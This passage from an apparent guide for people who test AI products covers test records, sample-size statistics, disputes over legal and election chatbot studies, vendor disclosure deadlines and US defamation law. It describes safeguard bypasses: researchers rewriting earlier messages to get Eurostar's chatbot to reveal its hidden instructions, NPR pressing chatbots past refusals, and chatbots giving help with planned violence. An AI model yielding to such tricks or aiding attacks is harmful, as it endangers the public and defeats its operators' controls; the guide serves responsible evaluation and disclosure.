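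Magesh, Surani and colleagues kept most of these records when they tested AI legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They publicly registered 202 questions before the test, pasted each into a new conversation, and saved every answer in full. They also tested GPT-4 for comparison and published its exact version and the instructions they gave it.

They also disclosed departures from the plan. They had tried one question before registering it, and they reworded some others during the test to get more factual answers. Neither change does much harm when the report admits it, but a vendor that discovered an undisclosed change could make it look like cheating.

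To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first three graders' marks. The two sets of marks agreed 85 percent of the time. That is good agreement for legal questions, but the marks still differed on seven answers, so a gap of two or three percentage points between products could depend on who did the grading.

The protocol should also define failure in advance. In Forum AI's test of four chatbots, nearly 36 percent of election answers contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An evaluator that chose between those definitions after seeing the scores would have trouble showing that it hadn't picked one for its more dramatic number.

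Testers who keep full records can use them to answer questions that nobody had when the test began. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, had been saving chatbots' answers about the midterm elections since July. Two days after the admission, IFPG's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reported that 869 of its 151,872 saved answers had quoted a Wedgewood poll. IFPG could not have found those answers if it had kept only scores.

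Most readers need only a short version of the method. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* prints its findings with a list of "ingredients" that includes the hypothesis and the sample size. Readers can see at once that the sample was small, with five questions put to five chatbots.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Good records didn't prevent a dispute over which product Magesh and colleagues had tested. In the first version of their study, released in May 2024, they compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI searches court decisions and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Thomson Reuters had a closer competitor to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but had refused the researchers' three requests for access to it.

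LawNext (2024) reported that Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only 18 percent. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for this kind of legal research. LawNext also pointed out that when the study quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that the technology reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero," it did not say that he was describing the Westlaw product.

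The criticism was largely fair, although the researchers had disclosed that Ask Practical Law AI was more limited and that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the other tool. Their results showed how Ask Practical Law AI performed on their questions, but not whether LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters had the better legal research tool. LexisNexis still advertised that its product gave accurate answers "at more than three times the rate" of its rival's, while conceding that the researchers had been limited in their ability to make a true head-to-head comparison.

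Critics also checked the paper's examples. One question included the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, and Ask Practical Law AI didn't correct it. Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm, put the same question to the Westlaw product, which corrected the error. The researchers hadn't counted that question in their scores, but an example still needs to come from the right product because many readers will remember a striking one better than a percentage.

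Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, and they tested it in late May. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
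| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | About 17% | 62% |

The Westlaw product was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower hallucination rate, according to Legal Tech News' *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates on Westlaw AI* (2024). The peer-reviewed version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) kept the main figures.

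Part of the gap in hallucination rates between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI may come from the length of their answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement. If each word were equally likely to be wrong, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its rate from 17 percent to roughly 26 percent. By this rough calculation, length could explain about half the gap. The original scoring was still reasonable, because a lawyer has to find the error in a longer answer too.

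LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it and that it had released an upgraded version in late April, after most or all of the testing. The researchers had acknowledged the upgrade and given the dates of their tests. An upgrade could make "Lexis+ AI hallucinates on 17 percent of questions" false, but not "Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of our questions in March and April 2024."

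With hindsight, the researchers would have done better to publish the LexisNexis results, report Thomson Reuters' refusal, and leave Ask Practical Law AI out of the comparison until they had access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters also wanted benchmarks and definitions set in partnership with the industry. Consulting vendors can catch mistakes like comparing the wrong tool, but if vendors had to agree to the definition of a hallucination, they could insist on a very narrow one.

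### The 2026 test of voting information

In autumn 2026 Anthropic raised a similar objection about how testers had accessed its product. IFPG had hired the consulting firm Dewey Square Group to test seven AI products on questions about 63 close election races. The researchers took the questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they would be ones voters were likely to ask.

In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that about a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers,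 the other four averaged about 7 percent, so the overall rate poorly reflected the rates of individual products.

Anthropic complained that part of the test had used its API. IFPG replied that Claude's web answers were similar, a claim based on an internal comparison, according to Bot Mutiny. Comparing the web and API answers was the right check, but an internal comparison does little to convince a skeptic. Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to requests for voting advice, so any match between the website and the API might not last.

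Meta made a stronger version of this objection in 2024, when it told Quartz that an election study "analyzed the wrong Meta product." The study had used Llama 2, a model for developers that Meta said the public would not use to ask about elections. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions.

An evaluator that needs the API for a large test can enter a random sample of the prompts into the consumer app by hand on the same day and publish both sets of answers. Even 50 prompts would probably reveal a large difference between the app and the API, though they could easily miss a small one. The evaluator should also write "Claude, through its API" wherever the report gives the API result.

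IFPG published these figures on 26 October, eight days before the election, and planned to release its full methodology afterwards. Waiting would have made the warning useless to voters, but vendors had to respond before they could examine the method fully. Gardner's announcement also omits the number of answers about voting that came from Claude. One wrong answer in three could mean 10 out of 30 or 100 out of 300, and the larger sample would be much stronger evidence.

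### How many prompts are enough

Suppose an evaluator gives each of two products 30 unrelated prompts. Product A fails on 12 of them (40 percent) and Product B on nine (30 percent). Those prompts are only a sample of the questions people might ask, so another 30 could give different scores.

A 95 percent interval shows how large this uncertainty is. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new prompts and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the product's true failure rate. The intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard choice for percentages from small samples.

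| Prompts per product | Product A | 95% interval | Product B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 failures (40%) | 25–58% | 9 failures (30%) | 17–48% |
| 360 | 144 failures (40%) | 35–45% | 108 failures (30%) | 25–35% |

If A fails 10 percentage points more often than B on 30 prompts, the margin of error is about 24 points either way, so A's true failure rate could easily be lower than B's. If the gap is the same on 360 prompts, the margin falls to about 7 points. A's true failure rate is then probably 3 to 17 points higher than B's, and the evaluator can say that A did worse.

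These margins treat the two products' answers as unrelated. If both products receive the same prompts, the evaluator can compare their answers prompt by prompt, which often gives a more precise result.

However, related prompts increase the uncertainty. NewsGuard's 30 prompts cover ten false claims, with three differently worded prompts for each. A chatbot that has never encountered a correction of a claim may fail all three, so the second and third provide less information than prompts about new claims would.

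Statisticians can estimate how many unrelated prompts a set like this is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each related group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, NewsGuard's 30 prompts count as 30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 15, independent prompts. The interval around a 40 percent failure rate then widens from 25–58 percent to about 20–64 percent.

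An evaluator can't fix this by asking the same 30 prompts 12 times each. That produces 360 answers, but if ρ is again 0.5, they give only about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the margin of error on the gap between A and B is about 18 points. Repeating prompts shows how consistently a product answers them, but the evaluator needs new prompts to learn how it handles other questions.

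### Choosing a sentence the result supports

The table shows what an evaluator could fairly write about Product A.

| Evidence | "Failed in this test" | "Fails often" | "Is the worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One saved wrong answer | Yes, on that question | No | No |
| 12 failures on 30 unrelated prompts, against B's nine | Yes | Probably, on similar questions, but the rate is very uncertain | No |
| 144 failures on 360 unrelated prompts, against B's 108 | Yes | Yes, on similar questions | Only of the products tested, and only if A did clearly worse than all of them |
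| The same scores from 30 prompts asked 12 times each | Yes | Yes, on those 30 questions | No, except on those questions |

"Failed in this test" is the safest claim because the saved answers can prove it. The claim still depends on defining failure fairly and testing the right product, as Thomson Reuters' objection showed.

Whether a report can say that a product "fails often" also depends on where the prompts came from. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions, and say their figures don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in lawyers' everyday work. They wanted to find out whether the vendors had solved hallucination, as some of the marketing suggested. The 202 hard questions were enough to show that they hadn't, but the results would not support the claim that one in three Westlaw answers is false.

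"The worst" is the hardest claim to support because some product always comes last. If ten chatbots all had a true failure rate of 35 percent and each answered 30 unrelated prompts, chance alone would typically produce measured failure rates of about 48 percent for the last one and 22 percent for the first. A headline calling the last one the worst would be wrong, even if every answer had been graded correctly.

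The wording of a finding should also reflect how hard the testers pushed. In NPR's test, described in McQue's story, all five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry," and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for at least some of its fictional voters. OpenAI objected that the test set out to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The results support "four of five chatbots suggested candidates when pressed," but "chatbots tell people how to vote" would leave out the refusals and the pressure.

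## Telling the vendor first: embargoes and the right of reply

Before publishing, an evaluator has to decide whether to give the vendor time to fix the problem, as security researchers do, or a chance to respond, as journalists do.

Following the wrong disclosure practice can do harm. Waiting 90 days to publish makes no sense when a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline. Calling the vendor's press office at noon about a story that runs at six is reckless if the story explains how to read other customers' files.

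The two kinds of notice also go to different people. A security team needs enough technical detail to reproduce the flaw, while a press office needs the allegations the report will make, including any that aren't about the product, such as a claim that the company ignored warnings. An engineer who acknowledges a bug report hasn't responded to those allegations on the company's behalf, so a report about a security flaw usually needs both notices. The table suggests what to do for some common findings.

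| Finding | Time to fix it before publication? | Chance to answer? | What to leave out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong date for an election | No, but tell the vendor at once | Yes | Nothing |
| Repeats false news stories more often than its rivals | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Helps plan an attack when asked in plain words | A few days | Yes | The dangerous instructions |
| Drops its safeguards in response to one unusual prompt | Yes | Yes | The prompt |
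| Lets one customer read another's files | Yes | Yes | Technical details, until the embargo ends |

### Fixed deadlines

An embargo with no end date lets a slow vendor keep a flaw secret for as long as it likes. Many security researchers therefore set a publication date when they report a flaw and keep to it whether or not the vendor has a fix.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes researchers' reports to vendors and helps the two sides agree on publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a publication deadline of 45 days after the initial report. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells vendors its publication plans in advance and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

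Under its previous rule, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixed it in time, users had another 30 days to install the fix before the team published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, with no extra 30 days. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

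AI is the reason for the change. Attackers can now use it to work out a flaw from the fix almost immediately, so withholding the details after a fix protects few people. AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reasons for shortening the deadlines on flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. A researcher who finds a flaw in Anthropic's own software could reasonably propose the same deadlines. Some security companies still allow longer. For example, VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days but no extensions.

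| Who reports the flaw | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely sooner | For fixes that need changes to standards or core systems |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Google's separate policy applies | Rarely, as with the Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws |
| Anthropic, for reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | For software that is hard to update, or flaws in a specification |
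| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix more serious flaws, while Project Zero sets the same deadline regardless of severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A uniform deadline works for a team that reports only serious flaws. An AI evaluator's findings may range from a wrong train time to help with building a bomb, so Anthropic's approach probably suits evaluators better.

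Project Zero will also stop making publication depend on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. The team and the vendor often needed several messages to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. The new rule suits AI products fairly well, because their faults often have no clear fix, while a 30-day period is easy to measure.

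### When delay protects users

Delay protects users if publication would tell attackers something new and the vendor uses the time to fix the flaw. Both are usually true of a flaw that exposes customers' files. Delay doesn't protect users from a wrong answer about an election, which can mislead voters without an attacker and reaches more of them every day.

Delaying publication of an ordinary wrong answer can still help if the evaluator needs time to check its own work. A week spent finding out whether the testers used the right product protects both readers and the vendor. After that, further delay mainly benefits the vendor, which may want to launch a new version first or keep the story out of the news before a big sale.

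It is harder to decide whether to embargo a jailbreak. If a prompt took a specialist two months to find, printing it could help people who would never have found it themselves. But after the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots on violence, its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that a user could get from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes," Security Management reported. If that is right, an embargo on the finding would keep very little from attackers. The center could still warn parents that a product helps users plan violence without repeating the product's advice on weapons.

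Before Project Zero changed its rules, it asked the vendors it reports to most often for their views. They worried that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to attack while companies were still learning to work faster. They also said that strict deadlines could push companies to fix flaws that were about to become public before more serious ones, or to give up on meeting deadlines. Silvanovich cites these concerns to explain why Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages.

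The worry about priorities applies strongly to chatbots, because a vendor can block the exact questions in a forthcoming report much faster than it can make the product more accurate.

An evaluator can announce that a product has a flaw before publishing the details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, along with the date the details will come out. The team gives no technical information at that stage, to avoid helping attackers.

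Such an alert can help a hospital decide whether to postpone buying a product. It is riskier for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account who hears that one exists can start looking for it. When the jailbreak produces help with weapons, the evaluator may do better to withhold even the product's name until the vendor has had a chance to respond.

Partial disclosure can also leave customers with a warning they can't act on. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the firm Alt Security had publicly identified five flaws that now had fixes and privately disclosed dozens more, many of which had no fix. All were in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Businesses that used such software learned that some of it was probably unsafe, but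 not which products. If Alt Security published a disclosure deadline for each flaw, these businesses would at least know when they could get the details.

### Finding the right channel

Companies have had years to build channels for reporting security flaws, but a chatbot's false or harmful answers don't fit them neatly. *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in collaboration with the National Cyber Security Centre, looks at how far cybersecurity approaches can help with the risks of generative AI, including safeguard failures.

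A prompt that defeats a safeguard might fit OpenAI's program on AI safety and misuse or Anthropic's disclosure policy. A list of 40 wrong answers about postal voting probably fits neither. A security team may close the report without passing it on, so the evaluator should send the list to the press office and any team that handles the model's behavior.

An evaluator that isn't sure how the vendor will classify a finding can ask. A vendor that says a wrong answer is "not a security issue" has given up its best argument for an embargo. VulnCheck applies a similar rule to ordinary software flaws and may stop waiting to publish if a vendor says it won't fix a flaw or issue a warning about it.

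The evaluator should read the reporting channel's terms before submitting anything. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, may require them to stay silent until the company agrees to publication. CERT/CC tells researchers to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw, and VulnCheck won't join programs that prohibit public disclosure. An evaluator that mainly wants to publish may have to give up the bounty and possibly the legal protection of the vendor's safe harbor, which may cover only people who follow its disclosure rules.

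### Eurostar's chatbot

In 2025 Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found several weaknesses in the customer-service chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Eurostar had a published disclosure policy and an email address for reports, but neither helped the firm much.

The chatbot's safety filter checked only the latest message in a conversation, so the researchers could rewrite earlier messages on their own computer, send a harmless new one, and the whole exchange would pass as safe. They used this to get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. They also made the chat window display web code of their choosing, and found that the system didn't properly check whether a conversation belonged to the person using it. They said they hadn't tried to open anyone else's conversations.

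City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* says researchers reported the chatbot's flaws to Eurostar on 11 June and wrote again on 18 June, but nobody answered. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, they reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July and were told to use the disclosure program, which they had already done. Eurostar had apparently outsourced its reporting process at about the time the researchers first wrote, and it later said it had no record of their warnings.

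City AM and Hackread say Eurostar then accused the researchers of blackmail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) gives a milder version, based on Pen Test Partners' account: a security executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the problem could be seen as blackmail. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners answered that "the definition of blackmail requires a threat to be made" and that the firm had made none.

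Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. This is plausible, because the researchers didn't show that they could reach anyone's data, and a chatbot that reveals its instructions to the user does little harm to other passengers. If so, Eurostar also had little to gain from secrecy.

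Pen Test Partners published on 22 December 2025, 194 days after its first report. That is more than twice the 90 days Project Zero allowed. City AM and Hackread both report that Eurostar fixed the flaws, but Donald told readers that his firm still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed all of them.

The researchers could have asked for outside help sooner. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC offers to help researchers reach a vendor that has stopped responding, and says that some researchers publish after giving the vendor notice. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, which in Eurostar's case would have been 26 June.

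A publication date in the first email, such as "We publish 45 days after every report", sounds like routine policy, but the same deadline may sound like a threat if it first appears in the middle of an argument. Pen Test Partners sells security testing and Eurostar hadn't hired it to test the chatbot, so a suspicious recipient might have taken the report for a sales pitch. An evaluator in that position should say at the start that it wants no money or work from the company and that it will publish whatever the company replies.

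### Cathedral and Anthropic

Anthropic responded to Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. The two companies agreed that Cathedral had gained access, but still disagreed about nearly everything else.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report by Cathedral that the Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

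Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bug-bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

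Outsiders can't settle this without a record of what the agents did. A researcher might open one file or 500 to prove that an intruder could read salaries, and only opening one fits easily with "minimum." The record matters more with autonomous agents because they can take far more steps in 12 hours than the people running them are likely to remember. A researcher who uses them should log every action and give the vendor the complete log with the first report.

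Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about how serious the intrusion was, partly because they judged it by different measures. Anthropic looked at what Cathedral had reached, which was a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Its spokesperson also said its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral was concerned with what the intrusion implied about other attackers, and called it a wake-up call for American companies. Both could be right, since a foreign spy might have used the same route and stayed longer.

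The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition AI, to review the draft. According to 凤凰网科技, Stamos thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though he said every company finds this difficult. His assessment is more useful than either company's description, although Cognition's coding agent competes with Anthropic's.

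Both companies also had money at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and Tangermann reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Neither interest shows that a company's account is wrong, but a reader should know about both.

The private notice worked well. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access the same day, told federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Other companies use that software too, so anyone who finds such a flaw should tell the suppliers as well as the company they broke into. Chowdhary notes that nobody has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws. Secrecy protected the suppliers' other customers before the fix, but those customers now have good reason to want the names so they can check whether anyone got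 into their systems.

### What to send and how long to allow

A right-of-reply letter should contain everything the vendor needs to answer the specific criticism: the product and version, the dates, the interface, the prompts and full answers the report will quote, the product's score, and the rule the graders used. If the report will call the product the worst of ten, the letter should include that ranking, though it needn't give the other nine scores. The evaluator doesn't have to send the draft, and doing so would invite the vendor to edit it.

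The March 2026 report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows why sending every vendor the same general letter is not enough. Security Management reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed attackers in more than half of their responses. To respond to that finding, every vendor would need the definition of "helped." Microsoft would also need the whole conversation in which Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles, and Character.AI would need all seven exchanges in which its chatbot encouraged violence.

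ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to users who had shown an interest in school violence. OpenAI might say that such maps are public and that a map alone isn't help with an attack. The testers' prompts had hinted at violent intent, so the strength of this defense depends on what they had written before ChatGPT supplied the map. Both OpenAI and the testers need the full exchange to argue the point properly.

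Security Management's article includes no vendor response to the test. It does quote OpenAI about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by someone the company had earlier banned. OpenAI said that user's violations hadn't shown "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified calling the police. A hurried reader could mistake this for OpenAI's answer to the chatbot test. A publisher that reuses an old statement should say when the company made it and what it was about.

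Five working days is a reasonable time for a vendor to reply to most AI test findings. A company can check one wrong answer in an afternoon, but it may need several days to find the right engineer and go through 150 answers. If the error is causing people to miss a voting deadline, 24 hours is enough. When a report compares several products, every vendor should get its letter on the same day and have the same time to reply.

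The evaluator should finish testing before it sends the letters, because a vendor that learns about a test may close the account or change the product. The vendor may call its lawyers, as CrowdStrike did, so the evaluator's lawyer should read the allegations before the vendor does. In England, asking for comment can help a publisher defend itself if the vendor sues.

### Publishing the answer

If the vendor finds a mistake, the evaluator should correct the report rather than print the mistake alongside the vendor's objection. If the correction changes the ranking, the evaluator also needs to tell the other vendors before publication.

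A vendor's objection that the evaluator rejects belongs next to the finding it disputes, with a sentence explaining the rejection. Readers won't connect a general statement about "taking safety seriously" at the bottom of the page with a particular wrong answer. Long statements can go online in full. The evaluator doesn't need to print a vendor's claims about its other products, or give a flat denial as much room as a specific correction.

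Some vendors won't reply. When ten AI companies ignored an invitation to comment on NewsGuard's 2024 audit, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre listed each by name as "No Response." Naming the companies that don't reply is fair to those that do, because "the industry declined to comment" would wrongly include them. The evaluator can also state when it wrote, to which address, and how long it allowed for a reply.

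A vendor's silence isn't an admission, because the vendor may not have seen the message. Eurostar first failed to reply because it had overlooked an email, so an evaluator who gets no answer should try a second route, such as a phone call or a named person in the press office. "Did not respond to two emails and a call between 3 and 10 March" is much harder to dispute than "refused to comment," which would be false if nobody had read the emails.

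### "We have since updated the model"

A vendor may reply that an update has fixed the problem. This is often true, but the result is still accurate for the date of the test. The report can keep the score and print the vendor's claim with the date of the update. It shouldn't say the problem is fixed unless someone has checked.

The evaluator can check whether a vendor's update fixes more than the prompts the vendor saw by holding some prompts back. Suppose a product failed on 40 percent of 360 unrelated prompts. The evaluator splits the prompts randomly in half and sends the vendor one half, along with every answer it plans to quote. After the vendor announces an update, the evaluator runs both halves again.

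If the product now fails on 10 percent of the 180 prompts the vendor saw and 38 percent of the 180 it didn't, the vendor has probably patched the responses to the prompts it saw without fixing the underlying fault. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the failure rate falls to about 10 percent on both halves, the improvement is probably real, at least for questions like these.

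The vendor may complain, with some reason, that it can't respond fully to a test when it has seen only half the questions. The evaluator can reply that the letter includes every answer the report will quote and that the full set of questions will be published with the report. If the evaluator plans to keep some questions secret for future tests, it should say so in the letter and the report.

A retest score should appear beside the original score rather than replace it. The other products in the ranking haven't had a second attempt, so moving the retested product up the table would reward its vendor for replying quickly. If the evaluator wants a new ranking, it has to retest every product.

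### Two timetables

No rule sets these periods for AI products. The first table is for an ordinary failure, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers about benefits or voting.

| Day | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes testing and grading, and saves every answer |
| 1 | Sends each vendor its results and asks for a reply by day 8 |
| 3 | Tries a second route to any vendor that hasn't acknowledged the letter |
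| 8 | Checks the objections and corrects any mistakes |
| 9 | Runs the prompts again on any product whose vendor says it has changed |
| 10 | Publishes, with the vendors' answers or a record of the attempts to reach them |

An evaluator that finds the error just before a deadline can do all this in two days by calling the vendor in the morning and publishing the next day without a retest.

The second table is for a dangerous failure that the public doesn't know about, such as a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to help with a weapon.

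| Day | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops testing once it has enough proof, and reports the details privately with a publication date of day 30 |
| 3 | Tries a second route if nobody has acknowledged the report |
| 15 | Asks CERT/CC or another outside coordinator for help if the vendor is still silent |
| 23 | Sends the press office the allegations, including any about how the company handled the report |
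| 30 | Publishes the finding and the vendor's answer, without the prompt or the dangerous output |
| 60 | Decides whether to release the prompt |

If people are already using the prompt to cause harm, the 30-day period should shrink to seven days, as it does for software flaws that attackers are exploiting. The letter to the press office would then go out on day five.

Security practice helps least with the decision on day 60. Technical details of a fixed software flaw help other engineers avoid the same mistake. A prompt that gets a chatbot to give weapons advice may help AI developers in the same way, but it may also work on a rival's chatbot whose vendor doesn't know about it. The evaluator can try the prompt on the other leading products before releasing it. If it works on one of them, that vendor should get its own 30 days.

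## Writing the claims: defamation and disparagement in the United States

Suppose a chatbot gets 46 of an evaluator's 200 questions wrong. The evaluator can use the chatbot's saved answers to prove that count, but not to prove that the chatbot "never works" or that the vendor knew about the errors and kept quiet. If the report makes either of those last two claims, even a very good test may not help the evaluator much in court.

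US law gives fairly strong protection to people who criticize companies, especially large ones. But that protection depends heavily on how the evaluator worded each sentence and what they knew when publishing it.

### What the vendor has to prove

One report can easily lead to both a disparagement claim over a statement mainly about the product, such as "the chatbot gets drug doses wrong," and a defamation claim over a statement about the company, such as "the company knew and sold it anyway." The table gives the usual rules, though states differ on the details.

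| | Defamation | Product disparagement |
|---|---|---|
| What the statement harms | The reputation of a company or person | Sales of a product or service |
| Falsity | A public figure must prove the statement false; on matters of public concern, a private company usually must too | The vendor must prove the statement false |
| Fault | Actual malice if the vendor is a public figure; usually at least carelessness if it isn't | In many states, actual malice or something close to it |
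| Harm | Courts sometimes presume it when the accusation is serious | The vendor must prove a financial loss, such as particular lost sales |

Disparagement is usually harder to prove because the vendor has to show that the report lost it money. When the car maker Suzuki sued Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, it had to prove "an intentional disparagement of the quality of property, which results in pecuniary damage." Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Suzuki in the case, quotes this definition in *Court Asked to Let Businesses Protect Their Good Name from False Reports* (2000).

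The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires actual malice in disparagement cases. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), the question came up in a 1984 case about loudspeakers, but the manufacturer hadn't contested the standard. A federal appeals court also declined to settle it in Suzuki's case. A vendor could therefore argue for an easier standard, though it would still have to meet whatever its state's law requires.

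Where actual malice applies, the vendor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than showing that it is probably true. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 decision that some public figures want the Supreme Court to overturn. In June 2026 the court turned down one such request, from the law professor Alan Dershowitz, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*.

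### When a company is a public figure

Some companies are so well known that courts treat them as public figures on almost any subject. Others are public figures only in a particular controversy, usually because they have taken a prominent part in it. Courts don't use a single test for companies, but they often consider how well known the company is and whether it sought publicity on the subject of the dispute.

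OpenAI or Google would struggle to argue that it is a private figure in a dispute over its chatbot's accuracy. A ten-person firm that sells an appointment chatbot to dentists might succeed. The evaluator could then lose because of a careless mistake, such as copying a score into the wrong row of a table, even if it honestly believed the result. Evaluators should therefore check a report on a small vendor at least as carefully as one on a large company, even though the large company has more lawyers.

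### Truth, opinion and official records

A statement can get minor details wrong and still count as true. Courts decide whether its "gist" or "sting" is true by comparing its effect on an average reader with the effect the exact truth would have had. If a report gives a chatbot's failure rate as 41 percent when the correct figure is 40, readers come away with the same impression. A typo that turned 14 percent into 41 would give them a different one.

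The Delaware Supreme Court used this test in January 2022 to reject a claim by Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Page objected to articles about an investigation into his alleged meetings with Russian officials. The court found the gist of the articles true because they had described the meetings as alleged and unproven, and there was a serious federal investigation.

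Opinions are safe if they don't imply a false fact. "We wouldn't trust this chatbot with a tax return" is an opinion, but "In our opinion, the company faked its test results" is an accusation that a court can find true or false. The safest way to publish a harsh opinion is to give readers the facts behind it, so they can disagree.

Courts also allow for exaggeration. In 2021 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by the commentator Candace Owens against the fact-checking company Lead Stories, which had put a "Hoax Alert" label on her claims about COVID-19. The judge thought readers would take the label as a warning about inaccurate information, not as an accusation that Owens had deliberately lied. The ruling gives some support to evaluators who label answers "FAIL", but labeling them "FRAUD" would be much riskier.

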